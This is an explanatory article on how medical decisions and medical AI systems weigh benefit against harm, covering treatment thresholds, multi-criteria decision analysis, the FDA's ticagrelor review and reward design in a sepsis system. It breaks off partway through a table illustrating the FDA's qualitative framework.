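# How medical AI weighs benefit against risk, and how to make the weighting explicit and auditable

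## How a medical recommendation weighs benefit against harm

Benefit-risk assessment is the judgement of whether a treatment's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, given the uncertainty in both. A doctor makes this judgement before prescribing a blood thinner, which helps prevent strokes but can cause bleeding. Drug regulators make it for whole populations and must set it out in a structured form. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make such judgements too. Some are hospital software that flags patients at risk, and others are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and converse with the public in text. More than 300 million people a week ask the chatbot ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

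Advice to see a doctor today or wait a week depends on how bad a missed illness would be compared with an unnecessary visit. An AI system usually leaves that comparison unstated, and its developers may never have written one down. People who study medical decisions disagree about how to make it explicit, and some decision theory makes their disagreement easier to follow.

### Probability and utility

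Medical decision analysis, a field that dates from the 1950s, breaks every choice into probabilities and utilities. A probability is the chance that an outcome will happen, and a utility is a number for how good or bad that outcome would be to someone, regardless of how likely it is. Trials and patient records provide evidence about the probabilities, but utilities have to come from people, and researchers have several survey methods for measuring them.

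*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes two boys whose doctor is considering growth hormone. One is eight, shorter than 97% of boys his age, with very low hormone levels and a mutation that explains them. Treating him is uncontroversial. The other is fourteen and has always been at the 10th percentile for height. His hormone level is borderline, and nobody has found a cause. Experts disagree about treating him partly because they use different cutoffs for hormone deficiency, but Yu and colleagues argue that at least as much of the disagreement comes from the trade-off between benefit and harm. The boy may think two years of daily injections are worth a possible two centimetres. His endocrinologist may weigh rare side effects against a gain that could be zero, and whoever pays for the drug may have a different view. They could all accept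 the same forecast of his adult height and still disagree about whether to treat him.

A recommendation therefore needs both probabilities and values. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) points out that a model's estimate that a man has a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer cannot guide a decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. Values cannot guide a decision without probabilities either, since someone who fears a stroke above everything else has no reason to take a blood thinner if their risk of stroke is zero.

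Estimating how likely an outcome is separately from judging how bad it would be also helps avoid double counting. A doctor who inflates the probability of cancer because missing it would be terrible, and then also acts at a low probability for the same reason, has counted the harm of a missed cancer twice. Anyone reviewing the decision afterwards would struggle to tell whether the doctor had misjudged the facts or cared a great deal about missed cancers.

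### The treatment threshold

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, joined the two inputs in a short formula in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the derivation. A patient has a disease with probability p, no further test is available, and the doctor must treat or not. That makes four possible outcomes, each with its own utility:

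- the patient is sick and gets treatment (U1)
- the patient is healthy and gets treatment (U2)
- the patient is sick and gets none (U3)
- the patient is healthy and gets none (U4)

The benefit of treatment is what a sick patient gains from it, U1 − U3. The harm is what a healthy patient loses by it, U4 − U2. Treating gains the benefit with probability p and incurs the harm with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when

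p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm.

At the point of indifference the two sides are equal, and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit).

The doctor should treat only if the patient's probability of disease is above p*. This threshold depends on how treatment affects people with and without the disease and how much those effects matter, but not on the patient's own probability of disease.

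Only the ratio of benefit to harm affects the result, and many people find that ratio easier to argue about as a comparison of two errors. Failing to treat a sick patient loses the benefit and treating a healthy one causes the harm, so benefit divided by harm is how many times worse a missed case (a false negative) is than a false alarm (a false positive). This is the error-cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which means doing a biopsy when the risk is above 10%. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor has in effect judged a missed cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A ratio of 19 puts the threshold at 5%, and a ratio of 99 puts it at 1%.

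A ratio of 1 puts the threshold at 50%. Software that labels patients "high risk" whenever their probability exceeds 50% therefore weights a missed case and a false alarm equally, whether or not its designers considered the question. Few clinicians would agree with that weighting. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* that in medicine people usually regard a missed case as the worse error, so a low probability can count as high risk.

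A developer can state in about one sentence how heavily a missed case is weighted against an unnecessary referral. A 2026 paper on a cancer classifier, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for referring a sample to an expert. It states that the 5% threshold weights a missed malignancy about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, and the 30% threshold about 2.3 times.

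Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and let a test result decide in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as the benefits and risks of the treatment, so advice to "get it checked" also rests on a weighting of benefit against harm.

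### Where a system should operate

A system that sorts many patients will make both kinds of error, and its threshold sets the mix. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. The true-positive rate is the share of sick patients the system flags; the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. Together they form its operating point. Plotting the pair for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows how well a system can tell sick from healthy. Where on the curve to sit is a question of values, and of how common the disease is. Liu and colleagues give the condition for the ideal point:

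slope of the curve = (harm / benefit) × (1 / odds of the outcome).

Suppose one man in ten has high-grade cancer, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a miss is nine times worse than a needless biopsy. The slope is then 1/9 × 9 = 1, and the system should keep lowering its threshold as long as each extra percentage point in the true-positive rate adds less than one point to the false-positive rate. If a miss is 19 times worse, the slope falls to about 0.47, and the system should accept up to roughly two extra points in the false-positive rate for each point gained in the true-positive rate.

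Changing the threshold can reverse the choice between strategies even when a test's accuracy stays the same. Vickers and colleagues imagine a test that detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the men without one. They score each strategy by its net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the false-positive share multiplied by the odds of the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, those odds are 1 to 9, so the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, the equivalent of finding three cancers per hundred men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is about 0.035 for the test and about 0.053 for biopsying everyone. A doctor who uses the lower threshold because they are more worried about missed cancer should therefore ignore the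 test and biopsy every man in the group.

### An invented example: strokes and bleeds

In this example, which uses made-up figures, a drug cuts a patient's yearly risk of stroke, r, by 60%. It also adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of major bleeding, whatever the patient's stroke risk. One stroke counts as w major bleeds. The number w is a weight, which measures how much one outcome counts relative to another.

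Measured in bleeds, the drug's benefit is 0.6 × r × w and its harm is 0.02. Treatment is worthwhile if

0.6 × r × w > 0.02, that is, if r > 0.033 / w.

Among 1,000 patients with a yearly stroke risk of 2%, 20 would have a stroke within a year without the drug. The drug would prevent 12 of those strokes but cause major bleeds in 20 more patients. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on w.

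| One stroke counts as (w) | Treat above a yearly stroke risk of | Patient at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| half a bleed | 6.7% | do not treat |
| 1 bleed | 3.3% | do not treat |
| 2 bleeds | 1.7% | treat |
| 3 bleeds | 1.1% | treat |

The table can also be read from right to left, to find the w that a treatment threshold implies. A doctor or an AI system that starts recommending the drug at a stroke risk of 3.3% is acting as if w were 1, and one that starts at 1.1% is acting as if w were 3, even if neither has ever thought about w.

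That inference holds only if the doctor or system accepts the stated effects of the drug. A doctor or system that believed the drug cut strokes by just 30%, and still used the 3.3% threshold, would be counting one stroke as equal to two bleeds.

The weight also differs from the error-cost ratio, because the ratio depends on how effective the drug is and the weight does not. In Pauker and Kassirer's formula, the "sick" here are the people who would have a stroke this year without the drug. Treating one of them gains 0.6w − 0.02, since the bleeding risk falls on them too, and treating anyone else loses 0.02. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.02 / (0.6w), the same as before. With w = 1, the error-cost ratio is 0.58 / 0.02, or 29. So someone can hold that a stroke is no worse than a major bleed and still rate a missed treatment 29 times worse than a needless one, because the drug prevents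 most strokes and harms few of the people who take it.

Djulbegovic and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, in people who had already completed 6 or 12 months of treatment for a clot in the veins or lungs. In a randomised trial, 42 of 594 patients on placebo had another clot (7.1%), against 8 of 602 who took the drug (1.3%), a relative reduction of 81%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8 percentage points. With the same trial data, the risk of another clot above which treatment is worthwhile depends on how bad a patient considers a bleed compared with a clot. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. Others would accept no extra bleeding, so no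 risk of a clot would justify the drug for them.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also show how easily the calculation goes wrong. The 1975 formula is for a patient who may or may not have a disease, but here the patient certainly has the condition and the uncertainty is whether another clot will follow. Putting the trial's figures into that formula counts the risk of recurrence twice and gives a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends and no doctor follows. Writing down the weights lets a reader find such a mistake, though it does not guarantee that the calculation is right.

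### How weights enter without anyone writing them down

Most weightings used in medicine were introduced through choices that looked technical, rather than through a calculation like this. The equation for kidney function is an example simple enough to examine in full.

Measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood is laborious, so laboratories calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. Yu and colleagues trace the value judgements in this estimate. One was to rely on studies whose participants were mostly Black or White, when nobody knew how well the equation would work for other groups. Another was to aim for closeness to measured kidney function rather than, say, getting patients onto a transplant list in time. To make the estimate more accurate, the developers also included race as an input, and guidelines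 recommended using it until 2021. The 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients.

In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, a clinical review. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the race term had an estimate of nearly 21 with it, and so could not yet start to accrue waiting time.

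The 2021 equation, which omits race, did not remove the error. In its validation data, the old equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units, and the new one underestimated it by 3.6. An overestimate can delay a transplant, while an underestimate can lead a doctor to cut a drug dose unnecessarily or turn away a willing kidney donor. Because the two errors are about the same size, accuracy for that group is not enough to choose between the equations. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, which means setting an error-cost ratio that does not appear in the equation.

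The US transplant network barred race-based estimates of kidney function in June 2022. In January 2023, it began letting patients recover lost waiting time, as described in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The study behind that report linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and found no significant change among other candidates.

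An LLM has no equation to take apart in this way. Yu and colleagues describe values entering at each stage of its training. Developers first choose a large body of text, remove some of it, and train the model to predict the next word. The text contains much medical advice, which reflects how cautious or bold its writers were. People then write example answers for the model to imitate. Next, raters rank the model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the LLM to give answers that the second model scores highly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the outputs.

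Suppose raters tend to prefer answers that send people to a doctor. Training will make such answers more common, so the model will advise a visit at a lower level of risk. That threshold implies how many unnecessary visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency, even though no rater specified a number.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had commented on the company's model outputs over 600,000 times by January 2026, and that their feedback shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". How urgently to send someone to a doctor is a decision threshold, and having physicians set it is surely better than leaving it to whatever the internet contains. But the announcement gives no figure for the threshold or for the balance of errors behind it, and the physicians may well have disagreed about both.

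Some training methods use written weights, but these do not solve the problem. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer. They weighted "essential" criteria at 1.0, "important" ones at 0.7, "optional" ones at 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall at 0.9. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met.

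These weights, however, apply to features of an answer, not to how bad health outcomes are relative to one another. A checklist for the stroke drug might have two items, "recommends the drug" as essential and "explains the bleeding risk" as important. An answer that only recommends the drug scores 1.0 / 1.7, or 0.59, and one that only explains the risk scores 0.41. These scores don't determine the stroke risk at which the recommendation should change. Gunjal and colleagues also had a judge model use the checklist to give an overall score without numerical weights, and this version performed best overall. They note that fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle. A developer who cares mainly about benchmark scores therefore has some reason not to specify even these weights.

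A weighting is explicit when someone has stated it in terms of outcomes, for example that one stroke counts as much as three major bleeds. It is auditable when someone other than its author can check that decisions follow it. With w = 3 and the drug described above, a system should recommend treatment to a patient at 1.5% yearly risk and advise against it at 0.8%, and an outsider can test this by entering both patients' details. If a hospital published w = 3 but its software recommended the drug only at yearly risks of 3.3% or more, the weighting would be explicit but the software would fail the audit.

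## The case for writing the weights as numbers

Decision analysts such as Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics generally want weights to be numbers that other people can check and dispute. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, observe that drug regulators have always traded benefits against risks, but until recently did so in panel discussions without modelling the trade-offs. Even without a stated weight, a committee that approved the invented stroke drug for patients at 2% yearly risk would be counting one stroke as at least 1.67 bleeds. If the committee wrote that weight down, a member who thinks a stroke and a bleed are equally bad could object, and everyone could see that the drug would fail under that member's weighting.

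Familiar statistics can also contain a hidden weight. Suppose doctors must treat 50 patients with a drug to prevent one stroke, and one in every 80 patients treated has a major bleed. Anyone who calls the drug worthwhile because 50 is smaller than 80 has counted a stroke and a major bleed as equally bad. Smith, van Til and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment*, call such weights implicit and contrast them with weights obtained by asking people.

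Chisholm and colleagues also argue that numerical weights suit the way people think, because experts are good at judging one effect at a time and at comparing the importance of two effects. Experts should therefore make those judgments and let a simple formula combine them.

### Multi-criteria decision analysis, step by step

They recommend multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores options on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the weighted scores. The invented stroke drug, which prevents 60% of strokes and causes major bleeds in 2% of patients a year, can again serve as an example. This time there are 1,000 patients with a yearly stroke risk of 5%.

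A group of decision makers first agrees on the options, here giving the drug to everyone or to nobody. Next it agrees on the criteria. Strokes and major bleeds are obvious choices, and the group might add the inconvenience of a daily pill. A bleed in the brain is also a kind of stroke, so the group has to define these criteria carefully. *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* (Sullivan, Zorenyi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the approach of the drug company AstraZeneca. It warns against counting a brain haemorrhage both as a failure to prevent strokes and as a side effect.

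The group then scores each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with 0 for the worst level among the options and 100 for the best. Fifty patients would have a stroke without the drug and 20 with it, so taking the drug scores 100 on strokes and going without it scores 0. The scores are reversed for bleeding and inconvenience.

These scores cannot simply be added, since 100 on strokes may matter far more than 100 on convenience. Most groups set weights by swing weighting, which compares the value of moving each criterion from its worst to its best level in the case at hand. *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis* (Su, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 82 drug studies that used MCDA and found swing weighting in 18 of the 22 that dealt with benefit and risk.

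To set the weights, the group imagines a worst case with 50 strokes, 20 bleeds from the drug and a daily pill for everyone. It then chooses the one of these it would most want to improve to its best level. Suppose it chooses strokes. Cutting strokes from 50 to 20 then gets 100 points. The group decides that cutting bleeds from 20 to none would be worth 40% as much, and sparing everyone the pill 10% as much.

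| Criterion, per 1,000 patients a year | No drug | Drug | Points for the swing | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 50 | 20 | 100 | 66.7% |
| Major bleeds caused by the drug | 0 | 20 | 40 | 26.7% |
| Inconvenience | no pill | daily pill | 10 | 6.7% |

Each option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by that criterion's share of the points. The drug has the best level only on strokes, so its total is 100 × 100/150 = 66.7. The no-drug option has the best level on the other two criteria, so its total is 100 × (40 + 10)/150 = 33.3.

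The exchange rates between outcomes are easier to debate than these totals. The group gave 30 strokes 100 points, or 3.33 points each, and 20 bleeds 40 points, or 2 points each, so one stroke counts as 1.67 bleeds. It also gave inconvenience 10 points, which makes a year of daily pills for 1,000 people as bad as three strokes. Some members may not have realised they were making that judgement, and they can change the 10 if they disagree with it.

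The points also imply a treatment threshold. Bleeding and inconvenience together subtract 50 points per 1,000 patients, so the drug has to prevent 15 strokes to be worthwhile, which it does when the yearly stroke risk is 2.5%.

### Sensitivity analysis and false precision

A total of 66.7 looks more exact than it is, because the group chose the weights of 100, 40 and 10 by discussion. MCDA therefore ends with a sensitivity analysis, in which the group changes its inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. With strokes at 100 points and inconvenience at 10, the drug stays ahead until the swing in bleeding is worth more than 90 points. At 90 points, one bleed would be as bad as 1.35 strokes. If some members want to give bleeding 40 points and others 70, they don't need to settle the difference, because the drug stays ahead either way. Chisholm and colleagues value this feature highly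 because it lets a group agree on a decision without agreeing on the weights.

The same check works for the evidence. If each stroke and bleed keeps its value but the drug prevents only 40% of strokes instead of 60%, it avoids 20 strokes, worth 67 points, which still outweighs the 50 points of harm. The two are equal at 30%, so a group that worries about the quality of the trial knows how far the true effect would have to fall below the trial's estimate to change the decision.

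Some analysts go further and replace each weight with a range. In stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis, a computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random and counts how often each option ranks first. If the group thinks bleeding could deserve anything from 20 to 120 points, with every value equally likely, the drug ranks first in 70% of draws. This result reflects the group's uncertainty, which 66.7 against 33.3 does not, but someone still has to choose the range.

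A sensitivity analysis tests only what somebody thought to vary. If the group left out a criterion, such as the minor bleeds that make people stop taking their pills, that criterion has a weight of zero, and varying the other weights will not add it. The simple sum also assumes that each prevented stroke is worth as much as the one before, and that the harm of a bleed does not depend on the number of strokes.

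### Why "how important is bleeding?" has no answer

Asking people how important each outcome is to them, without describing the swings, causes problems as soon as the stroke risk changes.

Suppose the same group considers 1,000 patients with a yearly stroke risk of 2%. The drug now prevents 12 strokes instead of 30 and still causes 20 bleeds. If a stroke is still worth 3.33 points and a bleed 2 points, the swings in strokes and bleeding are each worth 40 points. Inconvenience stays at 10. The drug now scores 44.4 and no drug 55.6. Bleeding's share of the points has risen from 27% to 44%, although the group still considers a bleed just as bad as before.

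A group that had instead recorded "strokes 100, bleeding 40, inconvenience 10" as the general importance of each outcome would reuse those figures here. The drug would again score higher, by 66.7 to 33.3, and a stroke would now count as 4.2 bleeds. Because the weights are fixed, the drug would score higher at any stroke risk, even 0.1%, where it would prevent fewer than one stroke per 1,000 patients while causing 20 bleeds. A group therefore can't say how important bleeding is without specifying how many bleeds and how many strokes are at stake.

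Researchers do ask the question without a range in published studies. *Benefit, risk and cost of new oral anticoagulants and warfarin*, a 2018 comparison of drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, took its weights from a cardiologist, an internist and a neurologist. Each doctor rated every criterion's importance on a line from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Apixaban scored 33, dabigatran 25, warfarin 18 and rivaroxaban 14. It is hard to know what rate of exchange between strokes and bleeds the doctors had in mind, if any. The article also describes warfarin as the lowest scorer, though rivaroxaban's score is lower. Readers can catch the error because the scores are in print, which gives some support to Phillips's side of the argument.

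The way people record their weights can also change who gets treated. Su and colleagues counted 11 weighting techniques in the studies they reviewed, and Sullivan and colleagues see no clear consensus on which is best. If the group had used a scale from 1 to 5 instead of points, the closest it could have got to 100, 40 and 10 is 5, 2 and 1, which doubles the weight of inconvenience relative to strokes. The weights would still favor the drug at a 5% stroke risk, but the implied treatment threshold would rise from 2.5% to 3%, so patients with a risk between those two figures would no longer get the drug because of the scale used.

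There is little evidence on how much the choice of weighting technique affects real decisions. Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker (2018), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, reviewed studies of whether to fund drugs for rare diseases. In Catalonia, 16 members of a drug committee gave consistent weights whether they used a five-point scale or divided up a fixed number of points. In the Netherlands, health economics students who compared criteria in pairs found the task difficult and often gave answers that contradicted one another. These studies are too small to settle the matter, so for now anyone who publishes weights should also publish the question that produced them.

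### How regulators and companies have used it

PROTECT, a drug-safety project under the European Union's Innovative Medicines Initiative, compared ways of assessing benefit and risk from 2009 to 2015. It recommended MCDA and three other methods for further testing. Chisholm and colleagues report that participants could choose any of the methods, and that they used MCDA for all six drugs they modelled. This shows that specialists found it usable. It is harder to establish whether MCDA led them to better decisions, because nobody knows the right answer in such cases.

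The manufacturer of Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), asked the European Medicines Agency to approve it for preventing anal cancer and its precursor lesions, and had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks in males. The usual method for vaccines compares the number of people vaccinated to prevent one case with the number vaccinated for each person harmed. The company considered that too limited and submitted a multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) comparing the vaccine with no vaccine. It consulted outside experts, converted the data on each benefit and risk to a scale from 0 to 100, and weighted the scales so that a point was worth the same on each. The vaccine scored 66 and no vaccine scored 46. Varying the inputs made little difference to the result.

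The size of the 20-point gap depends on the ranges the company chose for its scales, so it does not mean that the vaccine is 20% better or that it saves any particular number of lives. In the stroke example, the two totals add up to 100 because each scale runs exactly from one option's result to the other's. Here they add up to 112, so the company must have used wider ranges on some scales. To check the result, a reader needs the ranges and the weights, which can't be worked out from the totals.

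Smith and colleagues interviewed people at 20 drug and device companies in 2019, and one said that a numerical assessment "had actually overridden" the safety department's concerns and helped a product win approval. That may have been the right decision, but the company that built the model also stood to gain. The case shows that people can use an explicit weighting to win an argument as well as to open it to scrutiny, and that outsiders need access to the weights. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may prefer weights from independent experts or patient groups.

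The interviews also suggest that companies rarely use numerical weights. Fifteen of the 20 had used them at some point, but usually for a handful of products. A common complaint was that nobody could say clearly what they added. Smith and colleagues do not think every drug needs them, since a drug with large benefits and small risks will come out favorably under almost any weights.

### Ticagrelor

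The benefits and risks were much more closely balanced for ticagrelor, the first drug on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used MCDA. Ticagrelor stops blood platelets from clumping, which prevents heart attacks and strokes but makes bleeding more likely. AstraZeneca wanted approval to sell it to people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. The evidence came from the THEMIS trial, which the review *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease* summarises. The trial followed 19,220 people with type 2 diabetes and stable coronary artery disease for a median of 39.9 months. All of them took aspirin, and half also took ticagrelor. In the ticagrelor group, 7.7% had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 8.5% of those who took aspirin alone. Major bleeding affected 2.2% of the ticagrelor group and 1.0% of the aspirin-only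 group.

Over three years, doctors would have to treat 138 people to prevent one such event, and one in 93 people treated would have a major bleed (Armstrong, 2021, *Extending the Product Label for Ticagrelor*, editorial in *Circulation*). Per 1,000 people treated, that is about 7 events prevented and 11 major bleeds caused. The trial's own investigators concluded that the balance was unfavourable.

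That conclusion depends on how much weight a prevented event gets relative to a major bleed. The drug does more harm than good if the two count equally, but it is worthwhile if a prevented event counts as more than about 1.5 bleeds. The real problem is more complicated, because "event" includes both deaths and mild heart attacks, and some of the bleeds were fatal.

Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, report that the FDA's reviewers first made a qualitative assessment, which suggested that ticagrelor caused more harmful outcomes than it prevented. The reviewers thought this took too little account of how serious each outcome was, so they called in the agency's decision analysts. The analysts set up an MCDA with six criteria: cardiovascular death, heart attack, ischaemic stroke (the kind a clot causes), fatal bleeding, bleeding inside the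 skull and other major bleeding. The scores came from the trial, and the reviewers set the weights by making explicit trade-offs between the outcomes. According to Eggers and colleagues, the exercise led the reviewers to re-examine some of the uncertainties and made them more confident about approving the drug. The FDA approved it in May 2020 for people with coronary artery disease at high risk of a first heart attack or stroke.

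Canada's regulator reached a different conclusion from the same trial. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Brilinta* (the drug's brand name) estimates that treating 1,000 people for three years would prevent 7 deaths, heart attacks or strokes and cause 11 major bleeds. Health Canada judged the balance unfavourable for the trial population as a whole and approved the drug only for patients who had already had a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery.

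The two agencies may have used different weights, but the FDA also read some of the evidence more favourably. From the Canadian counts alone, one might guess that Health Canada valued one prevented event at less than about 1.6 bleeds and the FDA valued it at more. However, the agencies also differed on cardiovascular deaths. These were slightly more common with ticagrelor in the trial, but the FDA decided that the true effect was "at worst neutral", partly because the drug had reduced such deaths in an earlier trial of sicker patients. Armstrong thought one could equally argue the opposite for the healthier people in THEMIS.

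FDA staff published an account of the analysis in *Circulation*, so outsiders could see where the reviewers had disagreed. The reviewers differed most over the weights for stroke and for bleeding inside the skull. Armstrong attributes part of the difficulty to the categories, since a stroke can mean an arm that is weak for an hour or permanent paralysis of one side of the body. A single weight has to cover both, so two reviewers who picture different strokes will give different weights even if they hold the same values.

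Armstrong also criticises the analysts for excluding minor and moderate bleeding, which can make patients' lives worse and lead them to stop treatment, sometimes dangerously. The weights came from FDA reviewers. Armstrong wants the agency to set the importance of each outcome in advance and to involve patients, clinicians and trial specialists in a more public discussion.

Fixing weights in advance would deal with a weakness in the ticagrelor analysis. The reviewers chose theirs after seeing the trial's results and after their own first assessment had gone against the drug. However careful the reviewers were, an outsider cannot rule out that a wish to approve the drug influenced the weights. Involving patients is more complicated because they disagree with each other too. Suppose three patients give the swing in bleeding for the invented stroke drug 40, 70 and 95 points. The average is about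 68, which favours the drug, but the third patient's own weights are against it. A regulator has to make one decision for everybody and may accept that result, but a doctor or an AI system advising the third patient has less reason to accept it.

Chisholm and colleagues list as a strength of MCDA that its inputs belong to the group and not to any one member. That probably encourages candour, but readers cannot tell whether the weights came from a compromise between people who disagreed strongly or from people who all thought alike. Publishing the spread of individual weights without names would show this with little downside.

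The FDA may not repeat the exercise soon. A small team outside the agency's medical review divisions carried it out, and Eggers and colleagues report that this team had stopped operating by April 2025, after a reorganisation. They believe the FDA could easily rebuild it. The agency still has its written framework for benefit-risk assessment, which does not require numerical weights.

### Weights that AI developers already write

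Many AI systems already contain numerical weights, because training usually involves maximising or minimising a number. Software that predicts disease learns by reducing a penalty for wrong predictions. In cost-sensitive training, the developer multiplies the penalty for errors on sick patients by a factor c, so that the software misses fewer of them.

The effect is easy to calculate for the usual penalty, the logarithmic one. Without the factor, the software does best by reporting each patient's true risk, p. With it, the software does best by reporting

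c × p / (c × p + 1 − p).

With c = 19, a patient whose true risk is 5% gets a reported score of 50%. Flagging everyone who scores above 50% is therefore the same as flagging everyone whose true risk is above 5%, and it treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The weight is explicit in the code, but it also changes what the software reports. A doctor who takes the 50% for a probability will badly overestimate the patient's risk. A hospital that doesn't know about the factor might also apply its own 5% threshold to these scores. It would then flag patients whose true risk is only 0.28%, treating a missed case as 361 times worse than a false alarm (19 × 19), which neither the hospital nor the software company intended. It is usually safer to train the software to report true risks and put the weight in the threshold, where the hospital can see and change it.

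Developers also choose c for reasons unrelated to harm. When 5% of patients have a disease, developers commonly set c at 19 so that the sick as a group count as much as the healthy in training. That 19 corrects for the rarity of the disease and does not reflect the relative harm of the two kinds of error. An auditor who finds the number in the code therefore also needs to know why it was chosen.

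Systems that recommend treatments can learn from a reward function, a formula that gives points to each result. Reinforcement learning trains software to find the actions that earn the most points over time. Swing weights can be used as the points in such a formula. With the weights from the stroke example, and one major bleed as the unit, the reward would be −1.67 for a stroke, −1 for a major bleed and −0.005 for a year of daily pills. Software that estimated the risks correctly and maximised this reward would recommend the drug above a yearly stroke risk of 2.5%, the threshold implied by the group's weights. If the developer left the pills out of the formula, the threshold would fall to 2%. If the developer left out the bleeds as well, the software would recommend the drug to anyone with any risk of stroke. An LLM that is given the same weights in a prompt is not guaranteed to follow them,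 since its training did not optimise its advice for them.

A well-known medical system had a reward nearly as simple as that last one. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes software trained on hospital records to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the software recommended a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. Death is surely the most important outcome in sepsis, but this reward scores a survivor with failed kidneys the same as one who recovers fully, and a dangerous jump in dose is not penalized unless it changes whether a patient lives.

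In records from other hospitals, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses that the software would have recommended. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because patients who got other doses may have already been sicker. In a reply, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) looked at individual patients and challenged the treatment that the software recommended for them. The software may recommend a strange dose because the reward left out something that doctors care about, or because the software misjudged what the drugs do. New weights would fix only the first problem.

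Festor and colleagues (2022), some of them from the original team, then tested the system for four kinds of hazardous decision defined with help from clinical experts. The software made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in the records for three of the four kinds, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. The group then changed the reward to penalise hazardous decisions and retrained the software. The new version made fewer of them, with no loss in estimated performance.

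## The case for written reasons without numerical weights

Most drug approvals involve no numerical weights. Regulators in the United States and Europe lay out the evidence in a fixed format and then explain in words whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Both accept numerical analyses such as MCDA as extra evidence, but neither requires them.

### What US law asks of the FDA

US law allows the FDA to approve a drug only if it is safe and effective. Since every drug can do harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). In 2012, Congress also required the FDA to use "a structured risk-benefit assessment framework" when it reviews new drugs, in section 905 of the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act (FDASIA). The framework is meant to help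 the FDA consider benefits and risks in a balanced way, decide consistently and communicate the benefits and risks to the public. Congress did not change the criteria for approval or ask for numerical weights.

The FDA calls its framework a "structured, qualitative approach". It is a table with four rows and two columns, followed by an overall conclusion. A reviewer might fill it in as follows for the invented stroke drug, in patients with a yearly stroke risk of 2%.

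| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | 20 in 1,000 patients have a stroke each year | Strokes often disable people for life |
| Current treatment options | No other drug suits these patients | They need a new treatment |
| Benefit | 12 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients a year, in one two-year trial | The benefit is real and matters to patients |
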